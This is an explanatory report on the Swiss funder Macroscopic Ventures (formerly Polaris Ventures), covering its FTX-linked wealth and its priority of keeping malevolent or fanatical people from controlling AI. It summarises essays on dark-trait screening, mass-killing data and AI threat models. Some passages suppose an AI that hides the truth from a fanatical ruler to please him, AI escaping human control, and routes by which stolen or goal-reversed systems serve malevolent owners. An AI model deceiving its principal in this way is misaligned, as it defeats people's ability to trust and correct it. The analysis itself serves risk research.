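# Polaris Ventures (now Macroscopic) and its funding to keep malevolent people from controlling AI

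## The funder, its money and its stated priorities

Macroscopic Ventures is a Swiss nonprofit that makes grants and investments related to artificial intelligence, animal welfare and long-term risks to society. It began in 2019 as the Center for Emerging Risk Research and was renamed Polaris Ventures in July 2022, before taking its current name. One of its stated priorities is to keep malevolent or fanatical people from gaining control of very powerful AI. This priority concerns AI that obeys such people, whereas much AI safety research deals with AI that fails to do what its makers want.

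David Althaus, who has sat on the funder's board, co-wrote the two essays that set out the case for the priority, one from 2020 about malevolent people and a later one about ideological fanatics. The public record of how much money has gone to this priority is incomplete. The funder's published totals aren't broken down by cause, and its reported wealth has changed by hundreds of millions of dollars within a year or so.

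### One association, three names

In law Macroscopic is a *Verein*, the Swiss form for a members' association, with its seat in Basel. In the Center for Emerging Risk Research's *Transparency* (2021), the charity gave its number in the commercial register as CHE-455.562.321. The same number appears beside the present name in onlineinfo.ch's *Macroscopic Ventures*, a company-data sheet from June 2026. So this is a single legal body that has changed its name twice, and its history under the old names is its own. (Polaris Partners, a venture capital firm in Boston, has nothing to do with it.)

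Most of the dates come from a wiki on the EA Forum, the main discussion site of effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good. The wiki's editors first put the founding in 2020 and later corrected it to 2019. Macroscopic also gives 2019 in *Macroscopic Ventures*, its profile on the nonprofit jobs site Idealist. The wiki's editors date the name change to Polaris Ventures to July 2022.

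The second renaming is harder to date, but it presumably happened between December 2023 and 2025. The older entry, EA Forum's *Polaris Ventures*, still called the organisation Polaris when it was last edited on 19 December 2023. The current entry, EA Forum's *Macroscopic Ventures*, cites a page on focus areas that the funder published under its present name in 2025.

In 2021 the board had four members. Ruairí Donnelly, a co-founder, was president and Althaus was vice president. The other two were Jonas Vollmer and Daniel Kestenholz. By 2026 the organisation had a team of 14.

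### Where the money came from

Much of the early fortune came from cryptocurrency. Donnelly was one of the first employees of the trading firm Alameda Research, then chief of staff at FTX, a closely tied exchange that went bankrupt in November 2022. According to *Former FTX Executive’s Charity Generated Profits From Insider Token Prices*, the American Bankruptcy Institute's summary of a WSJ Pro Bankruptcy investigation, FTX offered early employees the chance to buy its new digital coin, FTT, at 5 cents in 2019, some weeks before the public could buy it at $1. Donnelly asked to take $562,000 of his salary in FTT, about 11.2 million tokens, and had FTX send them to the charity. The charity made millions of dollars by selling tokens in 2019 and 2020, while Donnelly still worked at FTX.

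The trade site CryptoPotato, citing The Wall Street Journal, attributes most of the charity's wealth to this one transfer. CryptoSlate's *Former FTX exec's charity seeks to claw back $30M in funds* reports that the charity sold the tokens at $1 and netted $150 million. Both figures cannot be right, since 11.2 million tokens at $1 each would bring in $11.2 million, and netting $150 million would require an average price of more than $13. CryptoSlate also reports that about $30 million of the charity's money was stuck on the exchange after the collapse, and that the charity had filed a motion to release it.

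Donnelly's lawyer, Jason Halperin, told the Journal that the tokens represented his client's unpaid wages and were not FTX's funds, and that nobody had accused Donnelly of misconduct. His law firm, Mintz, published the reply in *Former FTX Executive’s Charity Generated Profits From Employee Token Prices*.

### Assets and yearly giving

The figures for the funder's assets come from the EA Forum wiki. Those for what it paid out or planned to pay out come from the wiki, Granted AI (a search site for people looking for grants), and a 2026 Macroscopic job notice for someone to run its finances and compliance.

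| Date | Amount | What it measures | Who reports it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2020 | about $45 million | equity | EA Forum |
| Late May 2021 | about $350 million | equity, mostly illiquid | EA Forum |
| September 2021 | about $550 million | equity, mostly illiquid | EA Forum |
| July 2022 | about $200 million | assets | EA Forum |
| 2024 | about $10 million | grants | Granted AI |
| 2025 | about $30 million | grants | EA Forum |
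| 2026 | up to $100 million | planned grants and investments together | Macroscopic |

Equity is what an organisation would have left after paying its debts, and an illiquid asset is one its owner cannot quickly sell for cash at the listed price. A charity with $550 million in illiquid assets may be able to give away only a small part of it in a given year. The figures seem reasonably reliable for their dates. The version history on the EA Forum lists edits on 25 May 2021, 7 September 2021 and 22 July 2022, which match the months in the text. The editors cite a year-end review by Stefan Torges for the 2020 figure. Torges is from the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), a London research charity that studies how advanced AI could lead to suffering on a vast scale.

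A large holding of FTT would explain both the rise and the fall, since the total value of the assets would then move with the price of a single coin. This is a guess, as the wiki doesn't break down the assets. The bankruptcy of FTX can't have caused the drop from $550 million to $200 million, because the drop came more than three months earlier. Any loss from the frozen account would be in addition to that drop.

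The April 2026 wiki entry no longer lists a figure for the organisation's assets. The organisation can plan for up to $100 million in one year, so it has either recovered or found other sources of wealth. Its early stake in the AI company Anthropic is an obvious candidate for such a source.

The figure for giving in 2024, roughly $10 million, is the least well supported of the giving figures. Its only source is Granted AI, which misdescribes at least one other number. The site presents the $100 million as grants for work on catastrophic AI risks, but according to Macroscopic's own notice, that sum covers both grants and investments, and its purposes include animal welfare.

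The figure for 2025 has better support, from a comment by Althaus on the EA Forum. He wrote that the plan on "our website" had been to give around $30 million that year, but that the total might be closer to $40 million and could exceed $100 million a year in the coming years. The comment is undated and does not name the organisation, but he very likely meant Macroscopic, because the sums fit Macroscopic in 2025 and 2026 and he had been vice president of the same association. If so, the $30 million on the wiki may be the plan for 2025, and the true total may be somewhat higher.

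The 2026 figure is an upper limit that covers both grants and investments. The funder may later sell its shares in companies at a profit and give away the proceeds, but it doesn't get grant money back. The figures of $10 million, $30 million and $100 million therefore don't show that its giving has grown tenfold, although it has very likely grown a good deal. Macroscopic's Idealist profile gives the amount as up to $100 million "annually" and says the funder expects to deploy significantly more in later years.

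### The stated focus areas

In the job notice, Macroscopic lists three areas of work. The first is artificial intelligence, which covers governance, policy, AI welfare and cooperative AI. AI welfare is the question of whether AI systems could have interests that people ought to respect, and cooperative AI is research on how AI systems can avoid destructive conflict with one another and with people. Macroscopic describes the second area, "societal long-term risks", as "reducing risks from fanatical ideologies and malevolent actors". The third is animal welfare.

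Concern about dangerous people therefore has its own heading, at the same level as AI as a whole. The EA Forum's current entry groups the same interests differently. It lists three aims, which are addressing "catastrophic AI misuse by malevolent or fanatical actors", preventing conflict, and improving AI welfare. Its examples of how to pursue the first aim are compute governance and information security. Compute governance means rules and technical controls on who can obtain and use the chips that advanced AI needs. Information security here would mainly mean stopping thieves from copying a powerful model.

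The choice of description can change how much of the funder's money appears to go to this priority. Under the wiki's description, a grant for research on chip controls counts towards keeping AI from malevolent people. Under the funder's own description, it could equally count as AI governance, and the second heading might then cover only work on fanaticism and malevolence themselves, including work that has little to do with computers.

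Astralis Foundation's autumn 2026 call for proposals, *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*, has the same ambiguity. Astralis and Macroscopic offered around $10 million for work on how countries other than the United States and China could help make AI safe, with most grants between $100,000 and $2 million. Julian Hazell and Oscar Delaney, who drafted the call, warn of new weapons and of AI that escapes human control. They also warn that whoever controls the most capable systems, possibly only a small group, could hold power that nobody else could check. This last danger overlaps with Macroscopic's priority, but it also includes unchecked power held by a decent person.

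The funder's priorities were quite different in the wiki texts of 2021 to 2023, which list AI, the study of war and peace, game and decision theory, population ethics, and the question of which causes to fund first. They don't mention malevolence or fanaticism, which were both priorities by April 2026. This omission is weak evidence that the funder wasn't interested in malevolence before 2024, because the older list follows the association's registered purpose almost item by item, and such clauses tend to be broad and slow to change. The register sheet of June 2026 still lists the same fields, plus animal protection, and doesn't mention malevolent people, although Macroscopic was openly advertising the priority at the time. A board member had also published a long essay on malevolence in April 2020.

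### What the priority means

The term "malevolent actor" has a fairly definite meaning in this literature. It refers to someone with strong "dark tetrad" traits, who is therefore unusually willing to do harm. Those traits are narcissism (an inflated sense of one's own importance), psychopathy (a lack of empathy and remorse), Machiavellianism (a readiness to coldly manipulate others for one's own ends) and sadism (pleasure in other people's pain). Ideological fanaticism is different. It combines absolute certainty in a doctrine, hatred of those outside it and readiness to use any means, including violence, though a fanatic may be kind to his family and honest with his friends.

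People of both kinds have held power before, but AI changes how much one of them could do with it. Transformative AI is the usual term for AI powerful enough to alter society as deeply as the industrial revolution did. Much technical safety research aims at intent alignment, which means that an AI tries to do what the person in charge of it wants, whatever that is. Intent alignment protects people from an AI with aims of its own, but not from an owner with bad aims. An intent-aligned system might even serve such an owner better than human subordinates would, since they can refuse or stall.

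An s-risk is a risk of suffering far greater in scale than all the suffering on Earth so far. Althaus notes that the suffering of wild animals at its present extent does not qualify, and would do so only if someone spread such ecosystems to other star systems and refused every attempt to relieve the animals' pain. He worries more about fanatics because suffering of this sort is a by-product. Someone who loves wild nature might accept a version of it with less pain, particularly if offered something in return, but there is little to bargain over with someone who believes that sinners deserve endless torment and wants the torment itself.

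### Althaus, CLR and the funder

Althaus wrote the 2020 essay with Tobias Baumann when the association was about a year old, and he was its vice president by the following year. The comment about the $30 million suggests he was still speaking for it around 2025. He did the most to set out the case for this priority, and he was also in a position to help the association adopt it.

Funders often hire people for their ideas, or start from the ideas of the people they already have, and there is nothing improper in that. But if an outside foundation had read the essays, compared them with rival proposals and then committed money, its decision would be some sign that the argument had survived scrutiny by people with no stake in it. Macroscopic's decision is a much weaker sign of this.

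CLR is close to the funder as well. It has published its own work on malevolence, the EA Forum's editors list it among Macroscopic's past grantees, and the wiki's editors found the funder's 2020 equity in CLR's annual review. Money and information therefore passed between the two, regardless of how much their staff overlapped. When the essays, CLR's research and Macroscopic's list of priorities agree, they should not be counted as three independent sources.

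## The 2020 essay on malevolent people in power

Althaus and Baumann (2020), in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, argue that people with strong dark tetrad traits contributed to some of the worst disasters in history, and that advanced technology could let such a person do permanent harm. They give no probability for such a catastrophe, and claim only that the problem deserves more work and that keeping malevolent people out of power would be good on almost any moral view. CLR paid for Althaus's share of the work, and Jonas Vollmer, who was on the funder's board by 2021, gave comments.

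### What counts as malevolence

People who score high on one of the four dark traits tend to score high on the others, and low on altruism, humility and honesty. Some psychologists infer a single "dark factor" from this, much as others infer general intelligence from the tendency of people who do well on one kind of mental test to do well on the rest.

Everyone has these traits to some degree. Many people flatter their boss or enjoy a rival politician's embarrassment. Althaus and Baumann are concerned with the few extreme cases, people who would enjoy watching torture or kill old friends to secure their own position.

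The Psychopathy Checklist-Revised, a standard clinical test, has 20 items in two groups, one covering cruelty, grandiosity, manipulation and lack of guilt, and the other covering impulsiveness, angry outbursts and a lack of realistic goals. Someone who is cruel and manipulative but not impulsive is probably more dangerous than someone who is all three, because impulsive people tend to get caught. Most research on psychopaths uses prisoners, so it mainly describes those who were caught. *Reimagining malevolence*, a later primer on the EA Forum, similarly criticizes existing tests for picking out the people who do the most conspicuous harm rather than the most harm.

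### How such people reach power

Malevolent people may want power more than others do, since narcissism and Machiavellianism often involve an obsession with it. They may also be better at getting it, especially in revolutions, where reluctance to betray or kill a rival is a disadvantage. Althaus and Baumann write that such people "might even be overrepresented" among business, military and political leaders.

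Later evidence points the same way, but not strongly. In *What is malevolence?*, Althaus, Nguyen and Clare Harris (2024) cite a survey by Maier and colleagues in which candidates for German state parliaments scored 0.5 to 0.7 points higher than German students on the dark factor, on a scale from 1 to 5. That is a big gap, but the candidates rated themselves on only six items, and students differ from politicians in many ways besides ambition. In another study, of 1,526 people followed over time, narcissists were slightly more likely to supervise others at work.

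But psychopathy, particularly the impulsive kind, is also associated with prison, psychiatric admission and homelessness. Strong dark traits probably harm more careers than they help, and the worry is about the minority of people who combine them with self-control.

### Hitler, Stalin and Mao

The essay's main historical cases are Hitler, Stalin and Mao. Stalin gave detailed instructions for torturing his victims and ordered their loved ones to watch. Hitler had a film made of the executions of the men who plotted to kill him in 1944. According to his minister Albert Speer, he loved the film and watched it repeatedly. Mao also took pleasure in watching torture, though part of the evidence comes from Jung Chang and Jon Halliday's biography, which many historians of China consider unreliable.

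All three men presided over millions of deaths, but that doesn't show that their personalities caused the deaths. Althaus and Baumann acknowledge that historians may look harder for signs of cruelty in leaders who did great harm. They also acknowledge that the instability that brings dictators to power favours ruthless people, and that power may make people worse. They call the evidence linking malevolent leaders to wider dangers, such as great-power war and the spread of extremism, "fairly weak", and say they are "only somewhat confident" in those links.

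Their best reply is to compare leaders in similar positions. Khrushchev and Gorbachev broadly shared Stalin's ideology and ran the same state, yet did much less harm. Atatürk, Lee Kuan Yew and Juan Carlos I of Spain also held power in fairly autocratic systems and used it for relatively good ends. These cases are hand-picked, and Khrushchev faced different circumstances from Stalin. They cite only in passing a more systematic study by the economists Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken (2005), which examined economic growth after national leaders died in office by accident or from natural causes. Growth changed after such deaths, mainly in autocracies. This is decent evidence that individual autocrats matter, although it concerns growth, not atrocities.

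### How AI could make the harm permanent

Every past tyrant has died, and Stalin's death in 1953 ended the worst of his terror. Althaus and Baumann ask the reader to imagine Hitler or Stalin with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all the mental work people can. They also ask the reader to imagine him with mind uploading, the hypothetical copying of a person's mind onto a computer. With an intent-aligned AI, which tries to do what its operator wants, such a dictator would no longer need soldiers and officials who might turn on him. He would not have to die if he could upload his mind, and no foreign army could remove him if he controlled the whole Earth.

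Permanent rule of this kind would be an existential risk even if nobody died, because it would end any prospect of a better future. It would also be an s-risk, because nobody could restrain a ruler who enjoyed cruelty. Such rule may not require mind uploading, which is far beyond present technology, because an AI could in principle keep enforcing a dead ruler's wishes.

A malevolent person could also do great damage without ruling the world. Someone who likes taking risks and runs an AI project might ignore warning signs and release a system that nobody could control. Someone who readily makes threats might turn a dispute into a catastrophic war, and AI systems might pick up the same habits from the people who shape them. There is historical evidence that cruel people can win power and do enormous harm with it, but not that they could keep it forever. The claim that they could depends entirely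 on what future technology makes possible.

### Politics, AI training and genes

Among political remedies, Althaus and Baumann favour stable democracies, less polarisation, electoral reform and more women in leadership, since men score higher on dark traits. They concede that people have probably already found many of the best ideas here, including the separation of powers and democracy itself. They would add a strong norm against highly malevolent leaders, even when such a leader might serve a party's or company's interests.

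For AI, the essay recommends checking the character of the people whose judgements developers use to train it. Some proposals for aligning AI rely on feedback from a person or a panel, who would have great influence over how the system behaves. Training could also produce something like malevolence even if no malevolent person is involved. Psychopathy and sadism presumably evolved in some humans because they were useful in certain situations. If developers train many AI systems to compete with one another, the ruthless ones might likewise win, so the essay calls for training that rewards cooperation and trustworthiness.

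The most contested proposal is to select against malevolent traits when choosing embryos. The authors cite estimates that roughly 30–50% of the variation in adult personality is genetic, and that the environment siblings share accounts for only about 5–25%. Parents using in vitro fertilisation can already choose among several embryos, and future methods could allow much stronger selection. The authors say they don't advocate genetic enhancement as such, but that if people do adopt it, selecting against malevolent traits would be important. This would matter most if the same technology produces people of extraordinary intelligence, who would probably be overrepresented in powerful positions. They suggest avoiding embryos whose genetic scores for dark traits are above, say, the 99th percentile, which would leave the average person almost unchanged.

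They note that people have committed atrocities in pursuit of a "better" human, and warn that a government could select against all rebelliousness by calling it antisocial. They also warn that shifting a trait by more than one or two standard deviations could do more harm than good, and that highly intelligent sadists would pose risks greater than any plausible benefit. They think selection on personality would be technically hard too, because selection can readily use only the part of the genetic influence that comes from adding up the small effects of separate genes.

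"Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors" concludes that public advocacy of genetic selection would be premature. But it also suggests persuading sperm banks to screen donors for dark traits and show customers the results, which would be hard to do without some public advocacy. The genetics section is the weakest part of the essay, but the rest of the argument doesn't depend on it. A funder could accept the worry about AI while rejecting the genetics completely.

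### Could a test find them?

Much of the practical case depends on measuring dark traits. Psychologists usually do this with interviews and questionnaires, and a clever person can lie in both. Althaus and Baumann therefore call for manipulation-proof measures, which no one could pass by lying or acting. Ratings by former colleagues would be harder to fake, although the person may have charmed the colleagues or scared them into silence. Brain scans might be even harder to fake, but they would need a lot of scientific progress first.

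A trusted test might have helped even with leaders whom many people already suspected. Churchill thought Chamberlain had been wrong to trust Hitler, but believed he himself was right to trust Stalin. People who did see the danger had no proof, so accusing a leader was risky and others could dismiss the accusation as slander. If everyone trusted the test, each opponent would know that the others also knew about the danger, and they could act together.

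If dangerous people are rare, however, even a good test could flag more harmless people than dangerous ones. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 10,000 people apply for powerful posts and 100 of them (1%) are dangerous. The test catches 90% of the dangerous people and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. Rejecting everyone it flags would turn away 90 dangerous people and 495 of the 9,900 harmless ones, so only about 15% of those rejected would be dangerous.

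Ten of the 9,415 candidates who pass are dangerous, or about 0.1%, a tenth of the original rate. For a handful of posts with many good applicants, that reduction could justify the false alarms. It would not justify publicly labelling anyone a psychopath. A flag would be better used to prompt a closer look, such as a thorough background check.

The sum changes a lot with the share of dangerous people, which nobody knows. Althaus, Nguyen and Harris collect several estimates:

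| What researchers measured | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Psychopathy, all instruments | 11,497 adults in 16 samples | 4.5% (95% interval 1.6–7.9%) |
| Psychopathy, Psychopathy Checklist-Revised only | part of the same data | 1.2% (0–3.7%) |
| Narcissistic personality disorder, at least one symptom causing problems | 43,093 US adults | 6.2% |
| The same disorder, every counted symptom causing distress or problems | the same US adults | 1.0% |
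| Very high dark factor score | over 2 million visitors to a website | about 3% |

If 4.5% of the imagined candidates were dangerous, 46% of those flagged would be dangerous, three times the share in the first example. But a psychopathy score doesn't measure how someone would use power, and the results for narcissism vary sixfold within one sample depending on how strictly researchers count symptoms. The website's visitors also chose to take the test, so they may not be typical.

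In a survey of more than 37,000 people in over 30 countries, nearly 17% agreed that they would like to make some people suffer, even if it meant going to hell with them. About 21% said they would take a punch so that someone they disliked received two. These answers suggest that spite is common, but many respondents may have been thinking of a particular person who had wronged them, and wanting to hurt that person is very different from wanting to be cruel on a large scale.

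According to Althaus, Nguyen and Harris, nobody had a manipulation-proof measure of malevolence in 2024. One candidate is pupil size. Clare Harris, who comments on the EA Forum as Clare Diane, points out that most people's pupils widen within two seconds of seeing something upsetting, and that people have little conscious control over the muscles involved. She cites a study of 82 men from British secure psychiatric hospitals, in which the pupils of the 25 who scored highest on the cruel and manipulative side of psychopathy widened less than those of the 27 who scored lowest. In another study, of 73 male prisoners with histories of serious violence or sexual offences, men who scored higher for meanness showed a slightly weaker response.

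She calls both studies too small to be useful on their own. As in most research on psychopathy, all the men were prisoners or patients in secure hospitals, which is a problem because screening is meant to find people who never end up there.

Jamie Harris (2024), in *Reasons for optimism about measuring malevolence to tackle x- and s-risks*, is more hopeful, though the post is an argument and reports no new experiment. Harris suggests testing politicians and staff at AI laboratories when they are hired, promoted or reviewed. Harris also suggests that employers who don't want a fixed cut-off could treat the result as one piece of information, so even small improvements in the tests might win some early users. There is certainly demand for character tests, since American employers gave about 1.7 million polygraph tests in 1985, before Congress banned most of them in 1988. But people can beat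 a polygraph fairly easily, so this also shows that employers will pay for a test that doesn't work well. Measures that are hard to fake tend to be noisier than questionnaires, which makes them less useful for judging one person.

### The routes to an AI catastrophe

Screening would block only some of the ways a malevolent person could get hold of powerful AI. *Breakdowns of conditions for malevolence to cause an AGI-related long-term catastrophe* (Buhler, 2023) sets these out as a tree, in which some conditions must hold together and others are alternatives. In every case, somebody must first develop AGI. In the simplest case, a person who values destruction or suffering for its own sake then makes an AGI share those values.

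Such a person might run their own laboratory. It would need to be a serious competitor from the start or to obtain crucial material from the leading laboratory, by stealing it or buying it from a thief. Its AGI would also have to avoid being immediately overpowered by a rival system. The person might instead take control of the leading laboratory's system as a senior employee, an official with power over the company, or an outside hacker.

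Buhler adds less obvious routes, which begin with someone whose aims are nasty but not catastrophic. An AI might work out what that person would want after long reflection and arrive at something worse, or it might learn that person's aims incorrectly. An attacker could also reverse the goal of an AI built to promote welfare, so that it promoted suffering.

The tree shows where different defences would help, but it contains no probabilities, so it can't show which route matters most. Personality tests and background checks could stop a dangerous employee, but a laboratory needs good information security against a hacker or a hostile government. A rule that no single person can change a model's goals would help against both employees and intruders, without anyone having to judge a person's character. Controls on chips could make it harder for a malevolent group to build its own system.

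### Objections

The people it is most important to catch are likely to be the best at beating a test. Suppose the test in the earlier example caught only 30% of the dangerous candidates. Then about 0.7% of those who passed would be dangerous, only slightly less than the 1% before the test. The 70 dangerous candidates who passed would probably be the most skilled deceivers, and they would now have an official sign of good character. Althaus and Baumann recognise this danger, which is why they ask for measures that people can't fake. Until such a measure exists, this is a strong objection to using tests to clear people for high office.

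Governments could also abuse a test by branding their opponents as psychopaths. And it may be unfair to judge people who have done nothing wrong by traits they didn't choose and can't easily change. Althaus and Baumann answer that countries already accept very intrusive checks for top-secret security clearances because so much is at stake, and that a test could be useful even if only a few companies or departments adopted it. Their reply is reasonable on unfairness but weaker on abuse, because the worst governments would control their own tests and nobody could make a dictator take one.

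Other critics think institutions matter more than the character of leaders. A dictator depends on a small circle of generals and officials, so he benefits from rewarding them and repressing everyone else. Purging officers is also a common way to prevent a coup. An elected leader with the same personality would gain little from killing rivals. If these critics are right, strong courts and fair elections do more good than any personality test, because they also restrain the bad leaders a test would miss.

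Althaus and Baumann accept much of this, and even say that fanatical ideologies have plausibly had a much bigger effect on history than the personalities of individuals. They focus on personality because tens of millions of people already work against dangerous ideologies or for stable government, so the easiest improvements there have probably been made. This argument about where extra effort would do the most good holds only if something useful can be done about personality.

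Clare Harris discussed the question in comments on a podcast interview with the philosopher William MacAskill about the lessons of FTX's collapse. She understood the argument in the interview to be that good governance and reducing the influence of dangerous people were mutually exclusive strategies, and that governance was much more important and promising. She replied that an organisation can do both, and that good governance would not fully protect it from a malevolent person. Most research so far has been on systems, and she would like some of it to be on individuals. Of the possible reasons she listed for this neglect, she was most convinced that the problem may be too hard to make progress on. She is right that the two approaches are compatible, but the case for structural safeguards is stronger at present because many of them already exist, while there is no reliable test for malevolence.

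80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises people on careers that do good, expresses a similar doubt in its profile *Risks from malevolent actors*. It now rates the problem "Sometimes recommended", below its top priorities, and labels the profile "exploratory". Its advisers think work on malevolence could be among the best ways to improve the long-term future, but they know of fewer promising opportunities than in their top areas and are unsure how large the problem is compared with others.

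## The later essay on ideological fanatics and AI

In February 2026, nearly six years after the essay on malevolence, Althaus and his co-authors published *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, a companion piece about people who do terrible things out of conviction. They argue that fanatics played a large part in most of the worst mass killings since 1800, and that the worst futures may come from fanatics who command obedient AI rather than from AI that escapes human control.

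Althaus had planned this for some time. In an earlier note, *Two sources of human misalignment that may resist a long reflection*, he named malevolence and fanaticism as human values that might survive even a "long reflection", a proposed period in which humanity would think carefully before making irreversible choices. The authors thank Ruairí Donnelly, the funder's president in 2021, among others, for comments and discussions on the later essay. Their acknowledgements don't mention a funder.

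### What makes someone a fanatic

A fanatic's three traits are certainty, hatred of outsiders and readiness to use any means. Althaus and his co-authors trace the certainty to an authority the fanatic believes cannot be wrong, such as a holy book, a party or a leader. Rudolf Hess, Hitler's deputy, for example, declared that "the Führer is always right".

The most dangerous people have all three traits. The authors imagine a "Bayesian Nazi", who shares the Nazis' hatreds but revises his beliefs in response to evidence, so someone could still talk him out of them. Strong convictions alone don't make a fanatic. Martin Luther King Jr. held views that were radical in his day, but he was open to evidence and rejected violence.

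By this definition, perhaps 500 million to 1 billion people, or 6–12% of the world's population, are fanatics. This estimate is very rough, since many of the surveys behind it are 10 to 20 years old and some questions don't measure support for violence. One asked Americans whether God wants Christians to have dominion over every part of society, and about 20% agreed. The essay lists only three countries with clearly fanatical authoritarian governments: Iran, North Korea and Afghanistan. Together they have about 2% of the world's population and 0.5% of its economic output.

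Malevolent people are usually selfish, whereas many fanatics will die for their cause, so fanatics are probably harder to buy off. The serial killer Ted Bundy was malevolent without being a fanatic, and some fanatics commit atrocities out of sincere moral conviction. Many people with strong dark traits also wish they didn't have them, while fanatics tend to approve of their own hatred.

Still, the two often appear together, as leader and followers. The authors count Hitler, Stalin and Mao as both, and think narcissism may help drive someone to found an ideology. The followers are often ordinary people looking for meaning and certainty. Their loyalty keeps them from seeing what their leader is like, so a malevolent leader can gain millions of helpers who would never knowingly serve such a person. A personality test might catch the leader but would miss most of the followers. The authors now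 call most existing measures "almost useless" anyway, and doubt there is time to develop better ones.

### The killings since 1800

The essay's historical evidence is a list of 116 mass killings since 1800 that each caused more than 100,000 deaths and together caused 266 million. The ten worst account for 181 million deaths, or 68%. Althaus and his co-authors consider fanaticism a major cause of eight of these ten, including the Taiping Rebellion in nineteenth-century China, led by a self-proclaimed messiah, and the killings under Hitler, Stalin and Mao. Of the other two, they attribute the First World War mainly to rivalry between states and King Leopold II's rule of the Congo mainly to greed.

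They also sorted the deaths by motive and by type of government, counting only events with more than 500,000 deaths. Those events killed 253 million people, and the percentages are shares of that smaller total.

| Who did the killing | Deaths | Share of 253 million |
|---|---|---|
| Fanatical actors | 174 million | 69% |
| Non-fanatical actors | 40 million | 16% |
| Totalitarian regimes | 153 million | 60% |
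| Authoritarian regimes | 76 million | 30% |
| Democracies | not given | under 3% |

About 39 million deaths fall under neither motive, presumably because the motives were mixed or unclear. Totalitarian regimes with fanatical aims caused 138 million deaths, about 80% of the fanatical total and 90% of the totalitarian total. Because the two categories overlap so much, the figures can't show whether fanatical beliefs or totalitarian government caused more deaths.

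The authors think fanatical beliefs come before totalitarian rule. Hitler set out his programme in *Mein Kampf* in 1925, years before he took power, and Lenin called for a "war of extermination" in 1906. This is decent evidence that fanatics build totalitarian states. But plenty of people have written violent manifestos and never governed, so it also matters which institutions let a fanatic take power.

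The ranking involves many judgement calls. The authors split the Second World War into three entries, which puts more fanatical events in the top ten. Adjusting for world population would probably add the Napoleonic Wars and reduce the number of fanatical events from eight to seven. The authors count deaths from hunger and disease in three nineteenth-century cases with poor records, but leave out about 30 million deaths in the famine of Mao's Great Leap Forward and 25–30 million in famines in British India because those deaths seem to have been unintended.

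One critic told Althaus privately that it was circular to select intentional killings and then find that fanatics were behind most of them. Althaus replied on the EA Forum that people also kill on purpose for resources, strategic advantage or personal glory, so the result could have come out differently. He is right, and the fanatical share would stay above half even if the famines were included. Adding both to the 253 million, and counting neither as fanatical, would lower the share from 69% to about 56%. Counting the Great Leap Forward as fanatical, as Althaus would, gives about 66%.

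A more serious problem is that the people who proposed the theory also decided which killings were fanatical. In the same discussion, a Chinese-Indonesian sociologist raised the hard case of Indonesia in 1965–66, where killers murdered between 500,000 and 1 million people in an anti-communist purge that the United States encouraged. One of the essay's authors answered that fanatical anti-communism had largely driven the killing, and that it was a failure of liberal democracies to live up to their principles. Another commenter noted that Marxists say much the same about Stalin. If any mass killing for a cause counts as fanatical, the finding that fanatics did most of the killing is less surprising.

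The author's best answer was that liberal states have to hide such crimes from their own legislatures and newspapers, which often expose them later, while a one-party state deliberately removes those checks. This is plausible, but it supports having institutions that restrain people whatever they believe.

### A survey about hell

The worst outcome in the essay is a fanatic who uses AI to punish his enemies forever. Althaus and his co-authors surveyed 3,082 adults in six countries to find out how many people would want something like this. They kept the 1,084 who passed two attention checks, said they had answered honestly, and met a few other conditions.

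The main result counts only people who gave three consistent answers. They agreed that if hell didn't exist, people should create it to punish the evil forever, chose "forever" when asked how long the worst people should suffer unbearable pain, and said that at least 1% of humanity deserves this. Between 11% and 14% of respondents in the United States, Britain and Pakistan gave all three answers, as did between 19% and 25% in China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey. Two other versions of the hell question, which asked about creating a "system" of eternal pain, gave similar or somewhat lower figures.

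Asking for three answers filtered out a lot of noise. In Pakistan, 51% agreed with the statement about hell, 25% also chose "forever", and 10.5% passed all three tests. Even the last figure is doubtful, because only 13% of the Pakistani respondents answered carefully enough to be included in the sample.

Comparisons between countries are shaky too, since participants came from two recruitment websites whose users differ. Among Americans, 39% from one site were atheists or agnostics, compared with about 14% from the other.

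Support for creating hell had a correlation of 0.25 with sadism, which is weak on a scale where 0 means no consistent relationship and 1 means a perfect one. Squaring the correlation shows that sadism is associated with only about 6% of the variation in people's ranked answers. The correlations with questions about fanaticism were a little higher, at 0.26 to 0.37, but even the highest corresponds to only about 14% of the variation.

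The authors warn that people often answer abstract questions without meaning much by it. Someone rushing through a paid survey may read the hell question as "Evil people: Yay or boo?" Translation may also have changed the meaning. The authors add that with a powerful enough AI, carrying out a wish might take no more effort than ticking a box. Idle answers would then matter more than they do now, but only those of the few people who controlled such an AI, and a survey of the general public reveals little about them.

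### Why an obedient AI may not help

Intent alignment does not protect against a fanatical or malevolent owner, so Althaus and his co-authors ask whether a less literal kind of alignment would.

One proposal is for the AI to follow someone's idealized preferences, meaning what he would want if he knew more and had thought for longer. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI safety, called his version "coherent extrapolated volition". But a fanatic may not want to know more. The authors imagine the ruler of a theocracy who obtains superintelligent AI in 2040, after a lifetime of ordering torture and executions. If he learned the truth, he would see that his life's work was a series of pointless atrocities. An AI that aimed to please him might hide this and change the world to match his beliefs. Becoming "more the person he wished he were" might only make him more devout and more ruthless.

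Yudkowsky once suggested that terrorists wise enough to build an aligned superintelligence might also see that it should take everyone's values into account. The authors reply that fanatics could steal the technology without having the wisdom needed to build it.

Another proposal is to train the AI on written principles that don't depend on any one user's wishes. This works better as long as reasonable people choose the principles, but if fanatics choose them, the AI could end up strictly following *Mein Kampf*.

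The case against simple obedience is strong, but the case against idealized preferences is mostly guesswork about how fanatics would think in a situation nobody has ever been in. The authors cite an experiment by Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in which conversations with the AI model GPT-4 produced a lasting drop in conspiracy beliefs, even among strong believers. So some dogmatic people do listen to good arguments. But the participants could not retrain the model to agree with them, as a dictator might. The authors also think that someone might be able to design a fairer procedure, and that a fanatic might accept it if he expected it to prove him right.

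None of this makes alignment research a mistake, and the authors think it does good overall.

### Chips and stolen models

Althaus and his co-authors consider many political remedies, including reforming elections, reducing polarisation and defending democracy. They rate none of these as exceptionally promising and expect more from work on AI, though they say little of that work is new.

Compute governance works on the same principle as controls on uranium, which have helped to keep the number of nuclear-armed states to nine. Advanced AI needs huge numbers of specialised chips, which are easier to track than ideas. Governments can restrict chip exports, catch smugglers and require features that reveal a chip's location. The essay also recommends keeping large data centres out of autocracies, where a regime could seize the machines or copy the models on them.

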